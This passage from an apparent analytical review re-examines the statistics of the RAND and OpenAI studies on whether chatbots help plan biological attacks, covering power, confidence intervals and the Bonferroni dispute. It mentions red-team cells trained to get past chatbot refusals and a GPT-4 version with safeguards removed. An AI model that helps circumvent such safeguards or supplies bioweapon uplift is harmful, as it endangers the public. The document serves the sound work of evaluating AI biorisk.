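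The chatbot cells averaged 0.75 points lower than the internet-only cells on biology (p = 0.37) but 0.31 points higher on operations (p = 0.41). The largest difference in a chatbot's favour was 0.88 points, for LLM A on operations (p = 0.14). Mouton and colleagues attributed this to chance because they had compared two chatbots with the internet on two criteria, and only one of those four comparisons favoured a chatbot. They also found no conclusive evidence in the chat logs that LLM A had supplied the knowledge behind the better scores. Chance is a reasonable explanation, but four cells on each side are too few to establish it, and the 95 percent interval for LLM A's difference on operations runs from about −0.5 to +2.3 points.

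### What twelve scores can rule out

Mouton and colleagues give p-values but no confidence intervals. The intervals can be calculated from the scores in the table, but the calculations below are not RAND's.

A Welch t-test compares two averages without assuming that the scores in both groups are equally spread out. The standard deviation is 0.58 among the four internet-only cells and 0.99 among the eight chatbot cells. From these comes the standard error, which is roughly how far the difference between the averages would stray by chance if someone repeated the study with new cells:

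√(0.58² / 4 + 0.99² / 8) ≈ 0.46

Dividing the difference of −0.22 by the standard error gives *t* = −0.49 and a p-value of 0.64, which match RAND's figures. For groups of this size and spread, a difference is significant at the 0.05 level only if *t* is above about 2.24 or below about −2.24. The 95 percent interval therefore runs from roughly −1.25 to +0.80, about 1.02 points on either side of −0.22.

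The data are therefore compatible with a chatbot that makes plans considerably worse and with one that improves them by up to 0.8 points. A gain of 0.8 would be sizeable on this scale, raising the average plan from 3.5, which falls between "untenable" and "problematic", to 4.3, which is in the problematic range. If the true effect were that large, a study like RAND's would find a significant effect only about one time in three.

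To bring the average plan up to the satisfactory range, the chatbots would have had to add about 3.5 points, and the interval excludes any effect close to that for these teams and these chatbots. RAND's result is therefore good evidence that giving such a team a commercial chatbot in the summer of 2023 would not have been enough to produce a workable plan.

Some scenarios were harder than others, but comparing cells only within the same scenario doesn't make the estimate more precise. The chatbot cells averaged 0.78 below the internet-only cell in scenario 1, 0.15 below in scenario 2, 0.76 below in scenario 3 and 0.81 above in scenario 4. These differences still average −0.22, and the interval around that average widens to about −1.4 to +1.0. Leaving out any one scenario gives an average between −0.57 and −0.04, so the chatbot cells still score slightly lower, but the size of the gap depends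 heavily on which plans are in the sample.

Comparing averages can also miss part of the danger, since an attack needs only one good plan. The best of the 12 plans came from a cell with LLM A, and the worst also came from a chatbot cell. There were twice as many chatbot cells as internet-only cells, so a chatbot cell would have had a two-in-three chance of writing the best plan even if the chatbots made no difference.

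### How large a study it would take

Mouton and colleagues write that their sample could have detected a change of about 1.0 point. This matches the 1.02 points calculated above, which is the smallest observed difference that would have been significant. But if the true effect were that size, the observed difference would fall below the threshold about half the time, and the study would miss the effect. The true effect would have to be about 1.4 points for the study to have the customary 80 percent chance of detecting it.

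They add that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take a sample ten times as large, if everything else stayed the same. That estimate is too low. With 40 internet-only cells and 80 chatbot cells, the standard error would shrink by the square root of ten, from 0.46 to 0.14. An observed difference of 0.22 would then give *t* = 1.54 and a p-value of about 0.13. Getting the p-value down to 0.05 would take about 16 times as many cells as the study had, or nearly 200. An 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of that size would take about 33 times as many, or 400. At up to 240 hours per cell, 400 cells could take about 95,000 hours of work.

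A study large enough to detect a difference of a fifth of a point on a nine-point scale would not be worth running, because a difference that small is too little to worry about. RAND needed only enough cells to detect an effect large enough to matter. With the same spread of scores, 24 cells would have given it a better than 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of one point, and 84 cells would have given it the same chance of detecting half a point. A study with 24 cells would have been expensive but feasible.

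RAND could also reduce the spread in scores. The number of cells needed is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so halving the spread would cut the required sample to a quarter. Mouton and colleagues suggest several ways to do this, including recruiting cells with more similar skills and giving every cell the same background information at the start. They also suggest splitting the two broad scores into narrower ones, because two plans that both get a 4 for biology may have different faults. Walsh similarly suggests comparing why the plans failed as well as how badly, since the reasons could show where defences would do most good.

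### Why the team mattered more than the chatbot

The three extra cells all worked on scenario 3. RAND called two of them "crimson" cells. Their members had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or LLMs, and one cell had LLM A and the other LLM B. They scored 2.12 and 1.25, the third-lowest and lowest of all 15 plans. (RAND's separate scores for the lower plan, 3.00 for biology and 1.25 for operations, would give 1.94 rather than 1.25, but that would still be the lowest.)

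The study doesn't show whether chatbots can make up for inexperience. No crimson cell worked with only the internet, so nobody knows how badly such a team would have done without a chatbot. Mouton and colleagues acknowledge this and say that beginners weren't the main focus of the research. RAND's study therefore has the same gap as the MIT exercise for beginners, the group of most concern in the MIT paper.

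RAND added the "black" cell after seeing the red cells struggle to get useful answers. Its members were very experienced with LLMs and skilled at getting past refusals, but had no background in biology or operations. Their plan scored 5.24, the highest of the 15. However, the black cell finished late, and only four experts scored its plan, without the formal discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Subtracting half a point would leave about 4.7, below the best red cell's 5.11.

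RAND judged from the logs and from conversations with the black cell's members that they had read the scientific literature diligently, interpreted it well, and not relied on the chatbot for the central ideas of their plan. It therefore did not consider the chatbot the reason for the cell's success. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the published literature might be a more worrying resource than the chatbots. Walsh drew the broader lesson that the people on a team probably matter more than whether it has a chatbot.

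The scores of the 12 red cells fit that conclusion. Chatbot access accounts for less than 2 percent of the variation. The choice of scenario accounts for about half, though with three cells per scenario it would appear to account for about a quarter by chance alone. Most of the rest must come from differences between the teams, between the two chatbots and in how the adjudicators scored the plans.

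Some of the differences between teams were mundane. Members had different deadlines and other commitments, and some knew much more than others about biological research with possible military uses. Cells also disagreed about how much their attackers could realistically achieve, and some settled for less ambitious aims. One cell with LLM A built its operational plan on mistaken biological assumptions and scored 1.25 for biology, the lowest of the 15 plans. The internet-only cell in scenario 4 spent the first page of its plan disputing the scenario's premise.

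The internet-only group had only four cells, so one cell's score could change the average by more than the effect being studied. The cell that argued with its scenario scored 2.99. If it had taken the assignment more willingly and scored 4.00, the internet-only average would have risen by 0.25, which is more than the difference between the chatbot and internet-only cells. A larger study would also have difficult teams, but they would be spread over both groups and each would affect the average less.

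However, RAND's evidence about team make-up is weaker than its evidence about chatbots. RAND assigned chatbots to the red cells at random but did not systematically vary the teams' skills, and the three extra cells are too few to show which skills matter. Their results are a good reason to match teams more closely in the next study, but they can't show that expertise will always matter more than access to a chatbot, particularly a better one.

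### What refusals can explain

The cells' accounts of the two chatbots help to explain why cells with a chatbot scored about the same as cells with only a search engine. LLM A refused many detailed questions, especially about biology, so its users went back to the internet. One cell said it "defaulted to using Google instead". Another found that the chatbot saved time but offered nothing that wasn't in the literature.

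This result is valid for a product with its safeguards on, but it reveals little about what information the underlying model contains. RAND had given every cell a two-page introduction to chatbots that included advice on getting past refusals, and some cells sometimes succeeded. The scores for LLM A therefore combine the effects of the model's information, the strength of its safeguards and the cells' patience.

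LLM B answered more readily than LLM A, but its cells scored lower. Mouton and colleagues suggest that it may have given the cells false information they didn't check, or that checking took too much of their time. It also gave useful answers in small pieces. One cell thought the chatbot might have slowed it down, and another said that the longer they used it, the more facts they had to check. LLM B's results are better evidence than LLM A's of what a 2023 chatbot could contribute, because refusals were less of an obstacle. But only four cells used LLM B, and the 95 percent interval for their difference from the internet-only cells runs from about −1.6 to +0.5.

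The cell that used LLM B in scenario 1 was pleased with the model and reported getting the information it needed, but its plan scored 1.98, the lowest of the 12. Although this is only one case, it is a reason for caution about the MIT exercise and the hackathon, where much of the evidence that the chatbots had helped was the participants' own opinion.

Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum post *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism* (2024) also argued about refusals. Chris Leong questioned whether the result applied to open-weight models, whose safeguards a team could probably remove. Another commenter, aogara, agreed that RAND should have included unfiltered models but doubted that this would have changed much, because the black cell was good at getting past safeguards and still found its best material elsewhere.

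The black cell is the best evidence in the study for aogara's view, but it had access to LLM B, which already refused less than LLM A. RAND did not pair skilled users with LLM A, whose refusals had been the main complaint. Even a team that can get answers out of a guarded model may need several attempts, while a model without safeguards would answer every question at the first. OpenAI, whose experiment appeared a few days later, addressed this problem more directly by giving its expert participants a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse.

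### Is planning "beyond" the models?

Mouton and colleagues write that planning a biological attack lies beyond the "capability frontier" of the LLMs available in summer 2023. RAND's *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), the newsletter that announced the final report, went further and described existing LLMs as "not capable of helping to facilitate or plan such an attack". Walsh thought a similar line in RAND's press release might overstate the findings, because the study had tested only the writing of plans.

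The conclusion is too strong even as a claim about planning. The interval extends to +0.80, so the chatbots could have helped a moderate amount, and the study would usually have missed an effect of that size. The conclusion also doesn't distinguish between a model that refuses to answer and one that can't. Both have the same effect on a plan, but a user can sometimes get around a refusal and can't persuade a model to supply knowledge it lacks.

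The low scores don't support the claim either. The internet-only cells' plans were also unsatisfactory, so if bad plans showed that the task was beyond the chatbots, they would also show that it was beyond search engines. Mouton and colleagues suggest that planning such an attack may simply be very hard, and point out that the few biological attacks of the past fifty years killed an average of 0.25 people each. But they also consider that their researchers may not have imitated real attackers well, and that the study's design may have prevented anyone from writing a workable plan. They accept that either problem could produce a null result even if the chatbots were dangerous.

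The idea of a frontier comes from research on office work. Mouton and colleagues cite an experiment in which an LLM raised the quality of consultants' work by more than 40 percent on tasks within its abilities, but made them 19 percent less likely to reach the right answer on a task beyond those abilities. The consultants' losses were direct evidence that the model couldn't handle that task. The RAND study lacked such evidence because its chatbot cells did only slightly worse than the internet-only cells, and the difference was too small to tell a real loss from no effect or a modest gain.

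Elsewhere in the same report, the claims are much more careful. Mouton and colleagues say that the lack of statistical significance may be due to their small sample, and that they did not test models without safeguards or models with extra training for the task. They did not measure how far planning exceeded the chatbots' abilities, so they couldn't say whether the next generation would be capable of it. They write that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk", and that within the limits of their method they found no substantial advantage over the internet alone. The scores support that last statement well enough if "substantial" means roughly a full point or more.

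RAND didn't name the models it tested, because it wanted to study the threat from LLMs in general and avoid misconceptions about particular products. This makes the result harder to apply. As Walsh objects, readers can't tell whether the same model would give the same answer again, or which features of a model make it more or less useful to an attacker. The two chatbots behaved quite differently, and Mouton and colleagues suspected that the risks might vary from one chatbot to another. An average over two unnamed chatbots is therefore weak evidence about LLMs in general, even those from a single summer.

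The result is also dated, as the RAND team expected it might be. Brent and McKelvey warned about newer models, and a later RAND report, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, including Guest, 2026), tested seven LLM agents, which are models that can carry out tasks by using other software. The agents could choose specialised biological tools and take the first steps in using them, which could make such tools accessible to people with less expertise. Neither publication repeated the 2023 exercise, so they don't show that its result was wrong at the time.

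## Individuals answering set tasks: the OpenAI experiment

The OpenAI experiment avoided two weaknesses of the RAND study. RAND had compared a dozen teams, while Tejal Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI tested 100 people working alone. They also gave the experts in their treatment group a version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. But the students in the treatment group got the ordinary GPT-4, which could refuse such questions, so the experts' results are hard to compare with the students'.

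### Four groups of 25

Half of the participants were biologists with a PhD and professional laboratory experience. The other half, the student group, had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned 25 experts and 25 students to use only the internet, and the other 25 of each to use the internet and GPT-4. Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy that had supplied 18 of RAND's red-teamers, designed the tasks, trained the participants and graded the answers. All participants had to pass a criminal background check and sign a confidentiality agreement. The experts also worked at a secure site, without their phones and with a supervisor watching their screens.

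Each participant did five tasks, one for each stage in OpenAI's account of how someone creates a biological threat: ideation (choosing an agent), acquisition, magnification (producing enough of it), formulation (making it stable enough to use) and release. Every task concerned a different agent and process, so nobody who finished all five had learned how to make any one weapon. Separate tasks also have right answers, so Gryphon could write a detailed rubric for each. But participants never had to make the stages fit together, so the tasks could not expose the kind of failure seen in the RAND study, where one team's plan failed largely because its operations rested on mistaken biology.

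Participants had up to five hours, which was enough for all but two of the 100. The median participant took about three hours, and a typical task took 20 to 30 minutes. They did the tasks in random order so that practice would not favour any one stage.

OpenAI measured the answers' accuracy (including the key steps, scored from 1 to 10), completeness (giving the details needed to carry out those steps) and innovation (proposing new approaches). It also recorded how long each task took and how difficult the participant thought it was. A virologist with more than ten years' experience of assessing dangerous research graded the answers, a second expert confirmed the grades, and OpenAI checked them with an automated grader. The human graders could not see whether a participant had used GPT-4. Mouton and colleagues do not mention taking this precaution at RAND.

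A participant who left out an early step got no accuracy points for more advanced steps in the same part of the task, because in practice someone who fails at the early step cannot go on to the later ones.

This is more realistic than giving a point for every correct sentence, but it makes the scores more erratic. One fact can be worth several points, so two people who know almost the same amount can score far apart. A wide spread within each group makes a difference between the groups harder to detect. An average gain of one point is also ambiguous, because it could mean that nearly everyone did slightly better, or that a few people avoided an early mistake and did much better.

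### Slightly better answers, no faster

Participants with GPT-4 gave more accurate answers on almost every task. Experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 points higher for completeness, while students scored 0.25 and 0.41 points higher. None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons, although OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that a single test of total accuracy would have been significant.

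Participants with GPT-4 were no faster than those without it and did not rate the tasks as easier, although they opened fewer web pages per question. Innovation scores were low in every group, perhaps because well-known methods were good enough for the tasks.

The gain in completeness may partly reflect how people take notes. Chatbots write long, detailed answers, while people using a search engine do not always write down everything they find, even if they think it is important. OpenAI raises this possibility only for completeness, but it could also apply to accuracy, because graders can only credit steps that a participant wrote down. Long answers might also have let graders guess who had used GPT-4, though a detailed rubric leaves less room for such guesses to affect scores.

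### Counting the high scores

An average can rise because bad answers become mediocre, which would matter less than a few people getting nearly everything right. OpenAI therefore also counted how many participants in each group scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy on each task. It chose 8 as a level that would justify more concern, but noted that in principle only a 10 meant the person could carry out the step successfully.

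On almost every task, more people scored at least 8 with GPT-4 than without it. OpenAI compared the proportions with Barnard's exact test, which suits small counts, and found no significant difference on any task. Lowering the threshold to 7 gave similar results. Raising it to 9 or 10 was uninformative because very few people scored that high on anything except ideation.

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, pointed out that the experts with GPT-4, as a group, scored higher than those without it on all five tasks. On formulation, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the threshold score of 8, compared with one of the 25 without it. Marcus suggested that experts might be four times as likely to succeed at this stage with an LLM. But a score of 8 was below what OpenAI counted as success, and the ratio depends on only five people. Even if GPT-4 made no difference and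 the same five would have reached 8 anyway, random assignment would have put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group about 17 percent of the time.

Marcus also objected that the threshold was arbitrary and that thresholds throw away information. They do, since a 7 counts the same as a 1. OpenAI recovered some of that information by counting the tasks on which each person reached the threshold. The experts' gain on this measure was moderately large, but again not statistically significant. One would expect this result if GPT-4 gave experts real but modest help and the groups were too small to establish it, though chance could also have produced it.

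OpenAI acknowledges that a study of this size could detect only very large effects. With 25 people in each group, the true difference would have to be about 0.8 standard deviations for a single test to have the customary 80 percent chance of detecting it, even without correcting for multiple comparisons. OpenAI kept the study small partly because of cost and partly because every participant learns something about creating biological threats, and it wanted to expose as few people as it could.

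### Why the experts' larger gain is hard to interpret

The experts' gain in accuracy was more than three times the students'. This may mean that people need expertise to benefit from a chatbot, perhaps because experts ask better questions and notice wrong answers. OpenAI did find, in a small sample of conversations, that the experts asked more detailed questions.

However, the experts also had a different model. For security reasons, OpenAI gave the research-only GPT-4 to them alone, while the students had the version then available to outside developers. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of expertise from the effect of the model. With the research-only model, the students might have gained as much as the experts, or they might have been unable to use its answers.

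The refusals certainly hindered the students, since OpenAI saw them spend a fair amount of time trying to get round the safeguards, but how much is unclear. OpenAI searched for typical refusal phrases and found them in about 10 percent of the students' conversations and 1 percent of the experts'. When it had GPT-4 classify the responses instead, the gap was much smaller, with refusals or technical errors in 28 student responses and 17 expert ones.

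The models differed in more than their refusals. The research-only version wrote longer lists (18 items against 10 in one example), gave more statistics, and more readily cited sources with web addresses, some of them invented. The longer lists alone might have raised the experts' scores, because the rubric rewarded listing every step.

About half of the students used a chatbot every day, while very few of the experts did. OpenAI found no effect of experience with chatbots on accuracy, but the sample was too small to rule one out.

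Even the size of the gap between the gains of 0.88 and 0.25 is uncertain. Each gain is a difference between two groups of 25, so the gap combines the chance errors of four groups. If scores were equally spread out in all four, the margin of error for the gap would be about 1.4 times as large as for either gain alone.

To separate the effect of expertise from that of model access, OpenAI needed to give each model to both experts and students. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports a similar test from a few months later, using GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4. OpenAI recruited experts and novices and randomly divided each group between the internet, ordinary GPT-4o and a research-only GPT-4o without refusals. It published the results only as a plot of pass rates, and the accompanying text gives neither the number of participants nor any significance tests.

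*OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a blog post by an employee of Open Philanthropy, gives approximate figures taken from the plot: novices passed 20 to 30 percent of the time with the internet and 50 to 70 percent with GPT-4o. Novices can apparently gain a good deal, which is evidence against the idea that only experts benefit. The results do not show how well the students in the first experiment would have done with the research-only GPT-4, because GPT-4o was a different model and OpenAI may have changed the questions or the marking.

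### Who the students were, and how they used GPT-4

The students did not represent undergraduates well. Their median age was 25, and OpenAI found them more educated and experienced than it had expected, so it declined to draw strong conclusions from their results. They were even less representative of the people with little or no training who most worried Soice and colleagues.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) comes closer to that group. It used several LLMs and gave people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments up to 13 hours to work on computer-based tasks. According to the summary in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, those with an LLM did better than the internet-only group on nearly all the tasks and were 4.16 times as accurate overall. The students' gain of 0.25 points is therefore a poor guide to how much newer models can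 help beginners.

GPT-4 also had no tools in OpenAI's experiment, so it could not browse the web or run data analysis. The Decoder's *OpenAI explores how good GPT-4 is at creating bioweapons* called the results "preliminary at best" for this reason. The objection is stronger for data analysis than for browsing, because participants could search the web themselves and paste what they found into the chat.

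Participants given GPT-4 could choose whether to use it. A small but noticeable share never did, while others relied on it entirely and opened no websites. The experiment therefore measured the effect of having access to GPT-4, which is smaller than the effect of using it if the people who ignored it would have benefited. For example, if one in ten ignored the model and gained nothing, an average gain of 0.88 points would mean an average gain of about 0.98 for the rest. OpenAI argues that measuring access is more realistic because real attackers might also neglect a useful tool. That is reasonable for estimating the risk from people as they behave now, but it could understate how much the model would help a determined user.

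### Why OpenAI and RAND reached different conclusions

RAND concluded that LLMs did not help, while OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 might help experts find information. Their experiments differed in almost every respect:

| | RAND | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Teams of three | Individuals |
| What the main analysis compared | 12 plans | 50 experts and, separately, 50 students |
| Task | A complete attack plan for one scenario | Five unrelated tasks, one for each stage |
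| Time | Up to 80 hours per person over seven weeks | One session of up to five hours |
| Model | Two unnamed chatbots with safeguards | Research-only GPT-4 for experts, ordinary GPT-4 for students |
| Scoring | Experts judged feasibility and discussed their scores | Graders followed a rubric without knowing who had GPT-4 |
| Average score with a chatbot | Slightly lower | Slightly higher |

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the evidence, notes that OpenAI had more than twice as many participants as RAND, 100 against 45. Counting people understates the difference. Three people in a RAND team produced one score between them, while each of OpenAI's participants provided a separate comparison. (OpenAI had 500 answers in all, but five answers from one person are not as informative as single answers from five people.)

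OpenAI suggests that its conclusion may differ from RAND's because of its research-only model, larger sample, scoring, and task design, including shorter tasks done by individuals. But the two results may not conflict. Neither study found a significant effect, and RAND's data were compatible with a gain of up to 0.8 points on its nine-point scale. The two studies' scales are not interchangeable, but a chatbot that helped a little could easily have produced both results.

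The larger sample is the weakest of OpenAI's reasons. It makes an estimate more precise, but it does not push the estimate upwards.

The research-only model is a better explanation, at least for the experts, who rarely met the refusals that had hampered RAND's LLM A teams. But refusals alone do not explain the results, because RAND's LLM B teams met fewer refusals and scored lower, while OpenAI's students did slightly better with a model that still refused.

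The tasks and the scoring probably mattered at least as much. Chatbots are well suited to definite questions that take half an hour, and a rubric that gives credit for each necessary step suits the kind of answer they write. RAND's adjudicators judged whether a whole plan would work, and a long list of correct steps helps little if the parts contradict each other. RAND's teams also had weeks to find by ordinary searching whatever a chatbot might have given them on the first day.

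This last argument has a weakness, because OpenAI's internet-only participants were not short of time either. Nearly all finished early. They may have stopped when their answers seemed good enough, while the GPT-4 users went on to include steps the model had suggested. Nobody has tested this or the other explanations. Doing so would require giving comparable people the same tasks and changing one feature of the design at a time.

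### Why didn't the experts do much better than the students?

Some readers noticed that, with only the internet, the experts did not seem to score much higher than the students, even though a PhD and years of laboratory work ought to help with biology questions. In *GPT-4o system card*, a forum post about the later experiment, the writer again found it puzzling that novices scored about as well as experts.

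OpenAI reports that GPT-4 raised the students' scores on magnification and formulation to the level of the experts without it, so the experts must have been ahead on those two tasks to begin with. The experts were also ahead in the figures read off the GPT-4o plot, scoring 30 to 50 percent with only the internet. Still, these differences are smaller than one would expect if the tasks depended heavily on expert knowledge.

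This may be partly because the students were unusually experienced, and a PhD in one branch of biology may help little with a question about an unfamiliar agent in another. The tasks may also have tested how well people search and summarise, which a bright student can do about as well as a professor. Much of an expert's advantage may be practical skill, which a written answer cannot show.

The puzzle raises doubts about what the tasks measure. A common way to check a test is to give it to groups known to differ in the relevant ability and see whether their scores differ too. If a test of knowledge about biological threats barely separates PhDs from students, a small rise in scores with a chatbot is weak evidence that the chatbot provides no expert knowledge, because the test might miss that knowledge even in a person. OpenAI could have checked this better by including a few people who specialise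 in the agents concerned. If they had scored far above everyone else, a small gain from GPT-4 would have been more reassuring.

The experiment does not show that expert knowledge is of little use for planning an attack, or that a chatbot providing it is therefore little threat. It tested general biologists on five short written tasks. Even if their training did not help them much there, it might matter a great deal for deciding whether a method is working. OpenAI also warned against comparing the biologists with the students, because of how it had recruited the students.

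### Information was easy to find

The first of two general lessons OpenAI drew from the experiment was that dangerous information was easier to find online than it had expected. The participants' search histories showed that they could find detailed methods and troubleshooting advice without much difficulty, even for quite dangerous agents. This fits RAND's judgement that the chatbots it tested mostly repeated what was already public.

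But someone can find the right papers and fail to get a correct answer from them. Very few participants scored 9 or 10 on any task except ideation, even though they had internet access and time to spare. A chatbot could still help by choosing among sources and putting their contents in the right order, as a_g had argued when defending the hackathon.

The second lesson was that people are more likely to be held back by a lack of laboratory access or expertise than by a lack of information. OpenAI reasoned that bioterrorism has been rare even though the information is easy to find, so something else must be stopping people. This is plausible, but nobody in the experiment did any laboratory work, and attacks may instead be rare because very few people want to carry one out. OpenAI added that the physical obstacles could shrink, for example if more companies offered cloud laboratories, which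 run experiments for customers who never enter the building. An answer that scored 8 in 2024 would then be more dangerous than when OpenAI graded it.

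## Whether the OpenAI result was statistically significant

OpenAI reported no statistically significant differences after correcting for the number of comparisons. It said in a footnote that at least one result would have been significant without the correction. In February 2024 Marcus argued that the correction was a mistake and that the results should leave readers more worried than comforted.

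### How the Bonferroni correction works

A researcher who calls a result significant when its p-value is 0.05 or lower accepts a 5 percent chance of a false positive each time there is no real effect. Over many tests these chances accumulate. With 50 independent tests and no real effects, one would expect two or three false positives, and the probability of at least one is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 50 tests, the threshold becomes 0.05 / 50 = 0.001, and the probability of at least one false positive drops to 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 0.05. The drawback is that a result with a p-value of 0.01, which would be significant on its own, no longer is.

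OpenAI writes that it compared the groups "across all metrics, for each task, and for each cohort". Five measures, five tasks and two cohorts make 50 tests, which gives a threshold of 0.001, but OpenAI states neither the number of tests nor the threshold. If it corrected each measure separately, there were 10 tests at a time and the threshold was 0.005. By contrast, *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026), a study of programs written by LLMs, gives the calculation (5 × 2 × 2 = 20 tests, so a threshold of 0.0025) and lists the results that would have been significant only without the correction.

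OpenAI used one-sided t-tests, which looked only for an improvement with GPT-4. When the difference is in that direction, a one-sided test gives half the p-value of the usual two-sided test, so the result is more likely to count as significant. OpenAI repeated the analysis with the Mann-Whitney U test, which compares the ranks of the scores and so depends less on their distribution, and again found nothing significant.

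### Which difference would have been significant

In a footnote, OpenAI concedes that "if we only assessed total accuracy", with no adjustment for multiple comparisons, "this difference would be statistically significant". The accompanying passage gives two differences, a gain of 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. OpenAI does not say which one it means, or whether it pooled the two groups. The Verge, in a passage quoted on Ben Werdmuller's website, took the footnote to refer to all participants.

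With 25 people in each group, a one-sided t-test is significant at the 0.05 level when the difference between the groups is at least 1.68 standard errors. The experts' difference of 0.88 points would be significant if the standard deviation of people's average scores were below about 1.85 points, which is plausible on a ten-point scale. For the students' difference of 0.25 points, the standard deviation would have to be below about 0.53, which is hard to believe under a rubric where one missed step can lower a score by several points.

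If OpenAI pooled the cohorts, the average gain was about 0.57 points with 50 people in each arm, and the standard deviation had to be below about 1.70 for that gain to be significant. A standard deviation that small would also make the experts' gain significant by itself, provided it was similar in all four groups. So whether or not OpenAI pooled the cohorts, the experts' gain would probably be significant if it were the only one tested, and the students' gain probably would not.

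The experts' gain may pass the significance test only narrowly. OpenAI gives no p-value in the footnote, and for the gain to be significant in a two-sided test, the experts' standard deviation would have to be below about 1.55 rather than 1.85. Walsh overstates OpenAI's concession when he writes that without the correction "the results would have been statistically significant". OpenAI conceded this only for total accuracy, not for completeness or any single task.

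### Marcus's main argument

Marcus argued that the Bonferroni correction is meant for cases where a scientist with no prior hypothesis runs many tests and reports whichever one comes out significant. He said OpenAI needed only one test because it began with one obvious question, whether an LLM makes people more accurate. He described OpenAI's use of the correction as the opposite of p-hacking, which is running tests until a weak result looks significant, but guessed that it was not deliberate.

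He is right that testing the tasks one by one is a poor way to answer the overall question. Suppose GPT-4 raised scores on every task by 0.35 standard deviations, and scores on different tasks had a correlation of 0.3. With 25 people in each group, a typical p-value for one task would be about 0.11, well above 0.001. For the total score across the five tasks, it would be about 0.03, because the gains add up while errors that differ from task to task partly cancel out. A researcher who tested only the separate tasks would report no significant differences, even though the total gave reasonable evidence of an effect.

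The correction is appropriate for claims about particular tasks. For example, anyone claiming that GPT-4 helps with formulation has to account for the four other tasks that might have stood out instead.

Marcus also complained that OpenAI had reported neither a p-value nor the name of its test. The appendix now names the t-tests and Mann-Whitney tests and gives p-values for the analysis of high scores, but not for the total in the footnote. It is unclear whether the appendix named the tests when Marcus wrote. In a February 2024 copy of its overview, OpenAI already promises to discuss the limits of statistical significance, but the copy doesn't include the appendix. Bloomberg's *OpenAI says GPT-4 poses little risk of helping create bioweapons* (2024) quotes a sentence about "information acquisition" that differs from the wording on the current page, so OpenAI may have revised its text, or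 Bloomberg's reporter may have worked from an earlier draft.

### The case for correcting

OpenAI reported five measures and did not mention registering any of them in advance as the main one. Marcus thought accuracy was the obvious choice, and the report offers some support for this. OpenAI listed accuracy first, defined an accuracy score of 10 as successful completion of the task, and based its analysis of high scores on accuracy alone. But it said the study aimed to measure access to dangerous information, which completeness could also measure.

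An analyst choosing a single overall test could also have used the experts, the students or everyone together. With five measures, that makes 15 possible totals. If these were independent and GPT-4 had no effect, the chance that at least one would be significant at the 0.05 level would be about 54 percent. The totals overlap, so the true chance is lower, but it is still well above 5 percent. Someone who picks total accuracy after seeing the results therefore cannot interpret its p-value as if no other test had been possible.

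Even for accuracy, whether the experts' gain was significant depended on how OpenAI combined the tasks. The gain was not significant when OpenAI counted the tasks on which each person scored at least 8. Marcus could fairly reply that this count is the worse measure, but the two methods lead to different conclusions on what he regards as one question. A plan written beforehand would have settled which method to use.

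Correcting for 50 tests, which sets the threshold at 0.001, is still too strict. Accuracy and completeness probably rise and fall together, since a person who finds the right method is likely to find its details too, so the 50 tests offer fewer than 50 independent chances of a false positive. Holm's method, the usual refinement, relaxes the threshold after each result that passes. It would not have made any of OpenAI's results significant, because the smallest p-value must first pass the ordinary Bonferroni threshold, and none did.

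OpenAI's researchers do not appear to have replied publicly to Marcus. Aleksander Madry, who led the team and co-wrote the study, spoke to Bloomberg when it came out, before Marcus's critique. He said it was one of several studies on possible abuses of the company's technology. Bloomberg reported no comment from him on the statistics.

### Coin flips and the four experts

Marcus pointed out that the experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks in the analysis of high scores. The chance of five coins all landing tails is 1 in 32, or about 3 percent, so he considered the result significant "even by that crude measure".

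Coins are independent of one another, and these tasks were not, because the same 50 experts did all five. If random assignment happened to put the better biologists in the GPT-4 group, that group would tend to come out ahead on every task. How much this matters depends on the correlation between one person's scores on different tasks:

- **No correlation:** the GPT-4 group would win all five tasks by luck 1 time in 32.
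- **A correlation of 0.2:** about 1 time in 13.
- **A correlation of 0.5:** 1 time in 6.

Even a correlation of 0.1 raises the probability above 0.05. These figures ignore ties, which are common with small counts and would make five clear wins somewhat rarer. The pattern is mild evidence that GPT-4 helped the experts, but it is weaker than Marcus claimed.

Marcus quotes an academic friend whose remark has the same problem. The friend expected an analysis of covariance, which compares groups while adjusting for other differences between people, to give a "massively significant" result because nine of ten comparisons favoured GPT-4. If GPT-4 had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the probability of at least nine favouring it would be about 1 in 93. If the scores within each cohort had a correlation of 0.5, the probability would be 1 in 12. Counting wins also ignores their size.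 For the pooled gain in accuracy to pass even the 0.001 threshold in a simple t-test, the standard deviation would have to be below about 0.9 points, though adjusting for people's backgrounds could make the test somewhat more sensitive.

Marcus's other comparison was that four experts reached the formulation threshold with GPT-4 and one reached it without. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a one-sided p-value of 0.17 for this difference. The test OpenAI used also found no significant difference. Marcus had also picked this task out of five after seeing the table. In five independent tests with no real effect, at least one would give a p-value of 0.17 or lower about 60 percent of the time.

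The example does show how insensitive the study was. With one success among the 25 experts without GPT-4, six of the 25 with it would have had to succeed for Fisher's test to reach 0.05, and eleven for it to reach 0.001. Even if GPT-4 had made success on this task several times as likely, the study would probably still have reported no significant difference.

### What the correction costs in power

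Walsh did not take a side on whether OpenAI should have applied the correction, but noted that the same differences in score might have been significant with many more participants. Because the correction sets a stricter threshold, a study needs a larger effect or more participants to reach significance.

For a one-sided t-test with *n* people in each group, the smallest effect that a study has an 80 percent chance of detecting is roughly

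*d* ≈ (*z* + 0.84) × √(2/*n*)

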